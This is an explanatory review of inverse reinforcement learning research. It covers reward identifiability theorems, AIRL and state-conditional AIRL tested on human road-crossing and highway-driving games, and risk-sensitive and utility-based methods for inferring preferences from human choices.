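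A false belief about physics causes the same kind of trouble. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid, where a move to the right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for each outcome, while another takes away 1 point for going straight and gives 2 points for either diagonal. Both average 1 point, so they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where every move goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it. A Lunar Lander player with the wrong idea of gravity creates a similar mismatch, because she plans with different rules from those the learner assumes.

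The 2024 paper also proves that small changes in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. A driver who likes the motorway by 0.001 units and one who dislikes it by 0.001 units act almost identically but rank the roads in opposite orders. Excluding very small rewards does not prevent this, because a reward can reach any minimum size by including large positive and negative amounts that cancel out, while the part that determines behaviour remains tiny.

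### Two theorems about different rewards

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' analysis for using squared distance to measure reward error. This distance can be small for rewards that disagree completely and large for rewards that agree. The two motorway drivers, for example, have rewards only 0.002 apart.

They also object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, when most real problems have many. They call strong log-concavity a "rather opaque condition", and Hong and colleagues leave open whether it typically holds.

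The last two objections are closely related. If the learner can add a reward and a matching penalty without changing the predicted behaviour, the likelihood is flat in that direction. The constant c is then zero, which makes the bound of 2/c times the divergence infinite. Assuming strong log-concavity therefore rules out the ambiguity on which Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend.

In Lunar Lander that assumption may be reasonable. The learner can consider only rewards defined by the position of a landing pad, and no position can produce a reward on one stretch of the flight and a penalty on the next. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards in a way like this might avoid their negative results. They also describe their analysis as worst-case, meaning that a single contrived pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee. A learner that prefers simple rewards would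 probably never propose a reward of 950 followed by a penalty of 1,000.

With this restriction, the learner can recover the true reward only if it is among those that remain. If a player cares about saving fuel as well as reaching the pad, a learner that can vary only the pad's position will attribute her fuel-saving manoeuvres to that position. This risk is small with ten people playing a game that has one obvious goal, but much larger with a driver, whose reward nobody could reduce to a single number in advance.

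More data and larger networks would not correct such a mistake, nor would they help when the demonstrator follows a different decision rule from the one assumed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this second problem behavioural misspecification, and its error bounds apply within the maximum-entropy model.

*Supervised Reward Inference* cites Hong and colleagues' work as evidence that reward inference is fragile, but does not mention the reassuring theorem. It proposes training a network to predict rewards directly from examples of behaviour whose rewards are already known, without modelling the demonstrator. With enough examples, the network can learn that pilots who crash at a certain spot were usually aiming further on, without representing their beliefs about gravity.

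The approach does very well on Shah and colleagues' grids with simulated biases, but its guarantee holds only if later demonstrators behave like those in the training data. Hong and colleagues' clone has a similar limitation. It can correct for misjudged gravity because they trained it on landings where they knew the pad's position, but a new group of pilots might misjudge gravity by a different amount.

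## People crossing roads and overtaking cars in simulators

In the Lunar Lander experiment, the learner had to infer only the position of a landing pad. Kim and colleagues used AIRL on a harder problem, inferring a whole reward function, represented by a neural network, from people playing two road games. They expected AIRL to imitate people badly because it assumes unlimited foresight, whereas people look only a limited way ahead, and how far depends on the situation. The main scores measure how well the methods imitated people. The study also compares the rewards they inferred, but there was no true reward to check them against.

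### The two games

In the crossing game, the player sees a map from above and has 30 seconds to walk to the top of it, across roads with moving cars. She can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. She earns 5 points for each square she advances across a road and 50 points for each second left when she arrives. A collision ends the round and deducts 100, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on the car's colour. The smallest penalty equals the bonus for arriving two seconds sooner. The 52 players took a quiz on the rules, practised, and then played 5,803 rounds in total. Part of their pay depended on their score.

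Lee, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, recorded the highway data. They asked 47 students to drive as fast as possible along a three-lane road without hitting other cars. Every fifth of a second, the driver earned

0.2 × (speed / 10)² points.

Driving at the top speed of 120 earned 144 points a second, compared with 36 at half that speed. A crash lost the player 200 points and ended the round. The students evidently took risks, since 72% of their 4,089 rounds ended in a crash. They overtook every car in only 16% of rounds.

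Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each person. Everyone had played the same 40 maps in the crossing game and the same 22 traffic scenarios on the highway, so the researchers could keep 8 maps and 4 scenarios out of training and use them for testing. This gave eight test rounds per person in each game.

### AIRL against doing nothing

At each step of the test rounds, the model was given the situation and predicted the person's next action. The table also gives the log loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the person took. The time-to-collision rule sorts situations into eight groups and predicts each action as often as the person took it in that group. SC-AIRL is Kim and colleagues' own method.

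| Method | Accuracy, crossing | Accuracy, highway | Log loss, crossing | Log loss, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 48.5% | 79.4% | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial imitation | 46.0% | 61.1% | 14.22 | 5.76 |
| AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% | 15.67 | 4.42 |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% | 1.58 | 1.51 |

The highway accuracies are less impressive than they look because the drivers took no action on 79.4% of the steps. A program that always predicted "no action" would match cloning and beat AIRL by 16.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues reported 64% accuracy for AIRL on the same game and compared it with a chance level of 20%, since there are five actions. That baseline is far too low if their accuracy counts every step equally.

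Log loss is more informative. A program that ignored the traffic and always predicted each action with its average frequency in the test rounds would score about 0.77 on the highway and at most 1.27 in the crossing game. Cloning and the time-to-collision rule do better than that in both games. AIRL and SC-AIRL do much worse, and AIRL is the worse of the two. In the crossing game, AIRL's loss corresponds to a typical probability of about one in six million for what the person did, so its policy must often have put almost all its probability on the wrong action.

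Cloning has an advantage on these measures because it is trained to maximise the probability of the person's next action. AIRL trains its policy against the discriminator, which doesn't directly penalise a confident wrong prediction at a particular step. Cloning also benefits somewhat from memorising. In one training run, its accuracy in the crossing game fell from 76.5% on the training maps to 68.8% on the test maps, while AIRL's fell only from 57.0% to 54.4% but remained well below cloning's.

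### Letting the models play

Kim and colleagues let each model play the test layouts, because predicting single steps doesn't show what happens when a model's own mistakes lead it into new situations. They then compared each model's behaviour with that of the person it had learned from. The next table gives the average gaps in percentage points, and its action columns average the gaps for the five actions.

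| Method | Actions, crossing | Safe arrivals, crossing | Actions, highway | All cars overtaken, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 2.4 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 14.1 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 2.8 | 51.4 | 2.1 | 14.6 |
| AIRL | 6.6 | 28.0 | 3.1 | 12.3 |
| SC-AIRL | 3.3 | 17.8 | 2.4 | 11.9 |

The order partly changes. AIRL comes closer than cloning to the drivers' rate of overtaking every car and to their crash rate, where its gap is 16.3 points against 25.7 for cloning. The overtaking result is less impressive than it looks because the drivers overtook every car in only 14.6% of the test rounds, so a model that never managed it would have a gap of 14.6 points. In the crossing game, eight rounds per person are so few that even a perfect model would show an average gap of 12.2 points in safe arrivals, so Kim and colleagues decline to rank the models on that measure.

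People crossed safely in 52% of the test rounds, compared with about 79% for AIRL's policies and about 38% for cloned policies. AIRL's policies also did nothing less often than people, by 15.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues had also seen their agents do nothing less often than people on the highway, and suggested that the agents might not reproduce the pauses that come from fatigue or inattention.

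AIRL's safe crossings are weak evidence that it inferred what the players wanted, because the researchers added a reward of their own to the inferred one. They did this at the end of each training round, for every version of AIRL. In the crossing game, they added up to 100 points for arriving and subtracted up to 100 for a collision and 10 for running out of time. On the highway, they subtracted 50 for a crash. A policy could therefore learn to cross safely even if the inferred reward contained no useful information about cars. Ordinary adversarial imitation, for which the paper lists no such addition, crossed safely only about 1% of the time, but it also used larger networks, so the added reward alone can't account for the difference.

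### One reward and several planning depths

SC-AIRL, short for state-conditional AIRL, begins with a single reward network, r, which it shares among four policies. Each policy has a planning depth, h. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in the crossing game, and 12 to 24 steps on the highway, which is 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A policy of depth h adds up the shared reward over the next h steps:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁, with γ at 0.99.

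Each policy has its own critic, a network that estimates the value of what comes later. The discriminator compares the person's play with an equal mixture of the four policies, and its output trains the reward.

When this training has finished, the researchers freeze the reward and the policies. They then train one more network, the router, which looks at the current state and decides how much weight each policy gets:

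P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) · πₕ(a | s), where the sum is over the four depths.

They fit the router by maximum likelihood to the person's actions. For example, near a car in the crossing game, the two-step policy waits about 35% of the time and the ten-step policy about 23%. If the router starts with equal weights on these two policies and the person waits, the odds become 35 to 23 in favour of the two-step policy, a probability of about 60%. If the person usually waits near cars, the router will learn to give shallow policies more weight there.

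In the crossing game, AIRL reached 54.9% accuracy, a single five-step policy 61.0%, and a mixture with weights fixed for the whole round 61.7%. Letting the weights change with the state raised accuracy to 64.7%, so most of the improvement over AIRL did not require state-dependent foresight. On the highway, the same four models reached 62.9%, 65.4%, 67.5% and 71.8%, and the changing weights accounted for nearly half of the improvement.

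Some of this gain may have little to do with foresight. The router trains directly on the person's actions, as cloning does, so it gets some of cloning's advantage. Averaging several policies also helps by itself, because one policy can give a reasonable probability to an action that another all but rules out. Kim and colleagues tested an equal-weight average on the highway. In one training run it reached 68.8%, compared with 72.0% for the router and 62.4% for AIRL, so it achieved about two thirds of the router's gain over AIRL without choosing a depth. A stricter control would have averaged four policies of the same depth from separate training runs.

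It is also unclear how well h measures foresight. The short-sighted demonstrators that Chan and colleagues simulated ignored everything beyond their horizon, whereas a two-step policy here has a critic that estimates what comes after those two steps. Kim and colleagues show in an appendix that if the critics were exact, each policy would on average get the same training signal whatever its depth. The policies differ because the critics are imperfect, and the depth determines how much a policy relies on them. As a result, the router will tend to classify someone who waits at the kerb for a gap two cars away as shallow, even though she is presumably looking further ahead than someone who steps out.

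### Ten road segments in Google Maps

Kim and colleagues cite a much larger study as a precedent for limiting the planning horizon. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned rewards for road segments from about 110 million real trips. They measured imitation by how often a reward's best route exactly matched the traveller's.

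Their method first finds the best route to the destination from every point on the map, and calls its total reward V₀. It then applies the soft update from maximum-entropy IRL H times:

Vₕ(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + Vₕ₋₁(s′)), where the sum is over the available turns.

The model driver chooses noisily among all the paths through the next H road segments, then follows the best route. When H is 1, only the next turn is noisy, which is the per-action Boltzmann model. When H is unlimited, the model is maximum-entropy IRL. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, setting H to 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider every nearby path and approximate the rest.

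The model driver plans perfectly beyond the tenth segment, and an average car trip had about 100. This is quite different from assuming that drivers can't see past ten segments. The model would be just as wrong as before about a short-sighted driver who took a fast road into a predictable queue.

The gain was also tiny. With the richest reward model, the method matched 50.3% of car trips, against 50.1% for maximum-entropy IRL and 49.9% for the per-action model. Its lead over the next-best method had p-values of .051 for cars and .122 for mopeds and other two-wheelers, and the method didn't significantly improve the overlap between routes. Changing the reward had a much larger effect, as the same ten-step method matched only 45.5% of car trips with a simple linear reward.

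Software also partly guided the demonstrators. The trips come from the app's active navigation mode, where a driver normally sees a suggested route. When she follows it, the record partly reflects the choices of an earlier routing program. A horizon that works for these trips may therefore not work for drivers who find their own way.

### Better imitation, similar rewards

SC-AIRL imitated people better than AIRL did, but it inferred much the same reward. Kim and colleagues took the states in each person's recorded play, computed the reward each method gave all five actions, and correlated the two sets of rewards. The average correlation was about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. When they retrained one method from a different random start, the rewards from the two runs correlated at about 0.80 to 0.85 in the crossing game and 0.83 to 0.87 on the highway. Switching methods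 thus changed the reward only slightly more than retraining did in the crossing game, and hardly more on the highway.

Much of AIRL's trouble with imitation may thus lie in how it turns a reward into behaviour. The rewards do not simply reflect the players' habits. For the crossing game, Kim and colleagues sorted situations into ten types by whether the player was on a road and how close the nearest car was. Both rewards favoured walking on over waiting in all ten types, although in six of them people waited more often than they walked. Any caution in a policy trained on such a reward has to come from planning ahead or from the collision penalty the researchers added.

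The two rewards had a correlation of 0.75, but they differed most when the player stood off the road with a car very close. On a scale where 0 means indifference and 1 means always walking, AIRL's reward favoured walking by 0.20 in this situation and SC-AIRL's by only 0.05. An accurate reward is most important when the player is deciding whether to step out in front of a car, but the experiment can't show which reward was right.

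Agreement between the methods also doesn't show that either is accurate. Both learned from the same recordings, received the same end-of-round reward, and rely on the assumption that players know how the cars move. If a player consistently underestimates the speed of approaching cars and steps out too soon, both methods can infer a reward that makes her seem not to mind the risk much. The displayed score is the closest thing to a true reward, but a player may also enjoy a near miss or want the round to be over. Kim and colleagues treat the inferred reward as a description of one person in one environment, not as an identifiable true reward.

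### What the simulated players tested

The main experiment has no synthetic expert. The researchers could have trained an agent on the displayed score, had it play the same maps for the same number of rounds, and fitted AIRL to its play. If AIRL had predicted the agent well, that would suggest its 54.9% on people was due to how people behave. If it had predicted the agent equally badly, the training procedure or the small networks would be the more likely cause. Comparing the inferred reward with the score would also have measured how well AIRL recovered the agent's reward.

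In an appendix, Kim and colleagues used simulated players to test whether refitting the router would recover the measures of foresight that had generated the play. For each person, they ran the fitted policies and router on that person's maps or traffic scenarios, then fitted a new router to the simulated play while keeping the policies fixed. This is another matched test, like parameter recovery in cognitive science, and it doesn't test whether the method can recover a reward.

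In the test, people's ranking on depth shift, the change in average depth near a vehicle, was recovered well, with a correlation of 0.90 in the crossing game and 0.77 on the highway. The ranking on depth variability, or how strongly the depth depends on the state, was recovered less well, with a correlation of only 0.59 in the crossing game. When the researchers simulated players whose mixture of depths never changed, so that the true variability was zero, the new router's median estimate was still 0.25, compared with 0.43 for players with real variation. More than half of a typical person's apparent variability could therefore be an artefact.

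### Foresight, anxiety and impulsivity

Neither research group had a true reward or true depth to check its results against, so both looked for links with questionnaire answers. Lee and colleagues found that students who rated themselves as more impulsive scored lower in the highway game, with a correlation of −0.46. They then divided the driving situations into 121 combinations of speed and distance to the car ahead. The more impulsive students had higher inferred rewards in four of these, including some at top speed close behind another car.

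Lee and colleagues interpret this as impulsive people finding risky situations rewarding. But the impulsive students were also worse at the game. A driver who brakes too late will often end up at top speed behind another car, and AIRL, which has no model of late braking, may infer that she likes being there. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between reward and error. A model using the inferred rewards predicted the questionnaire scores with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for a model using measures such as game score and number of crashes. That comparison is biased towards the rewards, because Lee and colleagues included only those that already correlated with the questionnaire. They don't claim to know whether people experience the inferred rewards, and propose checking them against brain activity.

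Kim and colleagues found weaker links with foresight. In the crossing game, depth of foresight varied less in more anxious people (correlation −0.30, p = .033), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for game score. Simulated players whose mixture never changed produced a correlation of −0.24, so a link of this size can arise even if people don't adjust their foresight to the situation.

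The correlation also depends on how long the router trains. It was −0.08 when training stopped once predictions on held-back data stopped improving, and −0.34 after 10,000 steps, although the router trained for 10,000 steps had a much worse log loss on the test maps (2.20 against 1.50). The reported figure comes from 500 steps, which Kim and colleagues chose partly because the foresight measures agreed best between training runs at that length.

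In the highway game, people generally shifted to deeper policies near another car, and more impulsive people shifted further (a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for game score, p = .003). In the crossing game, people shifted to shallower policies near a car. More impulsive people again seemed to shift further, but the correlation of −0.25 was not significant (p = .080). Kim and colleagues interpret both results as impulsive people exaggerating the group's tendency.

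The highway result is hard to rely on despite its low p-value, because the ranking of drivers by depth shift barely repeated when the researchers retrained the models on the same recordings. The average correlation between runs was 0.20. They suggest a more direct test in which the same person is put under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth changes.

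## Fifteen people choosing between safe and risky rewards

Kim and colleagues studied how far ahead people look, but a choice can also depend on what a person has already won. Someone who can take a sure 50 euros or toss a coin for 150 may take the 50 if she has nothing and toss the coin if she already has 1,000. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) use a choice like this to argue that most IRL models cannot describe how people behave. Those models assume the demonstrator maximises expected return (the average over all possible outcomes) and chooses based only on the current state.

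The researchers asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a small game for money. They gave their method the reward and had it infer only each person's attitude to risk, so the study does not test how well the method infers rewards.

### Why the current state is not enough

A person with w euros ends up with w + 50 if she takes the safe option and w + 75 on average if she tosses the coin, so the coin toss is better by an average of 25 euros whatever w is. A synthetic expert trained to maximize expected reward will therefore always toss the coin. A Boltzmann-rational one will toss it equally often whether it has nothing or 1,000 euros, so neither expert's preference changes with w.

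A policy that depends only on the current state can't reproduce the switch either. The state is the offer, so the policy must assign one probability to tossing the coin. If half the demonstrations come from a person with nothing and half from the same person with 1,000 euros, the best-fitting probability is 50%, which predicts each of her choices no better than chance. An IRL method that assumes Boltzmann choice would estimate that she values the two options equally. Given that 50 euros are worth 50 to her, it will estimate that 150 euros are worth only 100.

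Her behaviour is non-Markovian, like that of the robot-arm operators, but it depends on her winnings rather than on the last half second of movement. Adding her winnings to the state would make it Markovian. Lazzati and Metelli object that an IRL method doesn't know the reward and so can't add up the winnings. It would have to store the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. The objection is weaker when the reward is money that anyone can count, as it is in their own study.

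### Utilities that curve

Lazzati and Metelli keep the reward and add a utility function, U, which turns a total return into the value that the person puts on it. She chooses the policy that maximises

E[ U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H) ], where H is the number of steps.

If U is a straight line, this is ordinary expected return. If U curves downwards (is concave), each further euro adds less than the one before, so she is risk-averse and prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. If U curves upwards (is convex), each further euro adds more, so she prefers the gamble.

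The square root is a concave utility that produces the switch:

| Already in hand | Sure 50 euros | Coin toss for 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | √50 = 7.07 | ½√0 + ½√150 = 6.12 |
| 1,000 euros | √1,050 = 32.40 | ½√1,000 + ½√1,150 = 32.77 |

The square root curves sharply near zero but is almost straight between 1,000 and 1,150, so a person who already has 1,000 euros treats the coin toss nearly as a risk-neutral person would. Some concave utilities don't have this effect. With U(G) = 1 − exp(−aG), money already won shrinks all differences in utility by the same factor, so even a very risk-averse person makes the same choice however much she has won.

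Demonstrations in a deterministic simulator also don't show how a person handles risk. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if every action has only one possible outcome, some policy that ignores past winnings is optimal for any increasing utility. When outcomes depend on chance, ignoring past winnings can reduce utility. In a four-step problem they construct, the best policy of that kind loses 0.5 on a utility scale from 0 to 4.

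### The money game

The game has four levels and five steps, and the player starts at Medium. At each step she chooses one of three actions, which pay these amounts in euros:

| Action | Low | Medium | High | Top | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 30 | 100 | 500 | None |
| Cash in | 0 | 60 | 200 | 1,000 | One chance in five of dropping a level |
| Climb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | One chance in three of rising a level |

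Players cannot drop below Low or rise above Top. Staying at Medium throughout earns a sure 150 euros. The policy with the highest expected return mostly climbs and earns 797 euros on average, but about 30% of the time it earns 120 euros or less.

The participants knew all the payments and probabilities. They said what they would do in 33 situations, each defined by a level, a step and a total won so far. Lazzati and Metelli filled in the choices for the other situations by assuming, for example, that everyone cashes in on the last step.

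Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on their past winnings. A risk-averse player could reasonably do this, for example, at High on the fourth step. If she cashes in there and again on the last step, she adds 400 euros or, if she drops a level in between, 260. If she climbs and then cashes in, she adds 200 or, one time in three, 1,000. Climbing earns more on average, 467 euros against 372. With the utility log(1 + G), which bends more sharply than the square root, she would cash in if she had won nothing so far and climb if she had already won 1,000.

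Lazzati and Metelli treat the ten participants as evidence for their model, but ordinary inconsistency could produce the same pattern. Nine of the 33 questions concern Medium on the fourth step, with winnings from 0 to 400 euros. That choice is almost a tie for a risk-neutral player, because cashing in is worth 108 euros on average and climbing is worth 106.67. Someone who ignored her winnings and gave her usual answer 90% of the time would answer all nine questions the same way only 39% of the time. Asking each question twice would have shown how much of the variation was noise.

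The wording may also have encouraged people to vary their answers, because several questions differed only in the amount already won. A player in a real game might not keep track of that amount.

### Which utility fits

Lazzati and Metelli then compared four utilities. For each one, they computed how much expected utility a participant's policy lost, as a percentage of the maximum possible, so a perfect fit scores 0%.

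One of the four was personal to each participant. The researchers asked eight questions of the form "what chance of winning 5,000 euros would you accept in place of a sure 100?" If the answer is 10%, then 100 euros have a tenth of the utility of 5,000. These are the average scores:

| Utility | Expected utility given up |
|---|---|
| Straight line, as in standard IRL | 28% |
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
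| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |
| Each participant's own | 22% |

The drop from 28% to 13% with the square-root utility is weak evidence that the participants were risk-averse, because the linear and square-root utilities have the same optimal policy in this game. The square root scores better at least partly because it shrinks the gap between large and small winnings, so any departure from that policy loses a smaller share of the possible utility. For example, a player who stays at Medium for a sure 150 euros gives up 81% of the possible average winnings but only 49% of the possible average square root of winnings, although climbing is optimal under both utilities.

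The personal utilities are more informative because they come from separate questions. They worked very well for one participant, whose score fell from 56% with the straight-line utility to 2%, and badly for another, whose score rose from 58% to 76%. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot apply a risk attitude measured on single choices across five steps of planning, which would fit the limited foresight that Kim and colleagues assume.

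For two participants, all four utilities fitted to within about 1%, so their answers are equally compatible with being risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. This ambiguity matters because two utilities can explain the same policy perfectly and still have no best policy in common once the payments or the probabilities change, as Lazzati and Metelli prove. Demonstrations in more environments narrow the range of compatible utilities, much as they do for rewards. Lazzati and Metelli's theorem guarantees a unique utility only when the person's best policies are known for every possible set of payments and probabilities.

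The participants described their choices without playing the game, and people may be bolder with imaginary money. They were also colleagues who knew enough about decision problems to read the game's tables. The most important limit for IRL is that the method was given the participants' reward, money, in advance. Lazzati and Metelli leave inferring the reward and the utility together to later work.

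### Following an erratic driver

Earlier experiments also inferred what people wanted, but had them act instead of answering questions. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017), ten people steered a simulated car with a joystick. They had to follow another car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the leading car made one of five manoeuvres, chosen at random, and it slowed sharply 2.5% of the time.

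Some drivers dropped back just before each new manoeuvre, while others stayed close throughout. To describe the difference, Majumdar and colleagues assume that a driver has a set of probabilities in mind, P, and judges a plan by its average cost under the worst of them:

ρ(Z) = max E_p[Z], taken over every p in P, where Z is the plan's total cost.

If P contains only the true probabilities, the driver is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible set of probabilities, she prepares for the worst outcome however unlikely it is. The method infers P and the weights of the cost function from one minute of driving. The researchers then predicted the driver's distance from the leading car over another minute, so the scores measure imitation. These are the errors for four of the drivers and the average of all ten:

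| Driver | Risk-neutral model | Risk-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very cautious) | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| 8 (close follower) | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Average of all ten | 6.0 | 5.9 |

The risk-sensitive model did better for eight of the ten drivers, by up to about 30%, but its error for driver 9 was so large that the average hardly improved. The set inferred for that driver contained almost every possible probability. Majumdar and colleagues think this may mean that one minute of data was too little.

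In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), the same group (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues) improved the method and repeated the experiment with ten people in a realistic driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. This time the risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for every driver, by between 2.6% and 22%, with an average of 10.6%. The improvement was generally largest for the more cautious drivers.

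Neither experiment can distinguish caution from a mistaken belief about probabilities. The researchers told the drivers what the leading car might do but not how often, whereas the risk-neutral model used the true probabilities. In the joystick game, a driver had a 47% chance of never seeing the sharp slowdown in the one-minute practice round. A driver who overestimated how often it happened would also drop back, even without any special aversion to risk. A fairer comparison would use a risk-neutral model that also estimated the probabilities each driver assumed. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) had already reported a brain-imaging study in which a risk-sensitive model fitted people's choices significantly better than a standard one.

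The assumption about risk can change the inferred reward as well as the predictions. For the most cautious driver in the simulator, Singh and colleagues obtained similar cost weights from both models, so the risk-sensitive model's better predictions came from how it represents risk. For another cautious driver, the weight on not falling too far behind was 0.64 with the risk-sensitive model and 0.23 with the risk-neutral one, while the weight on not getting too close was 0.07 and 0.19, respectively. Under the risk-neutral model, her caution was thus attributed to a weaker wish to keep up. The risk-sensitive model predicted her driving about 13% better, but her true weights are unknown.

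Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated the people in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, so they could check the inferred reward. They inferred rewards from preferences between the uncertain outcomes of a robot's movements among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. When the simulated people were risk-sensitive, the rewards recovered by a learner based on prospect theory led to substantially smaller losses than those recovered by a learner that assumed expected utility. This is again a matched test, because the better learner used the same model of risk that had generated the preferences.
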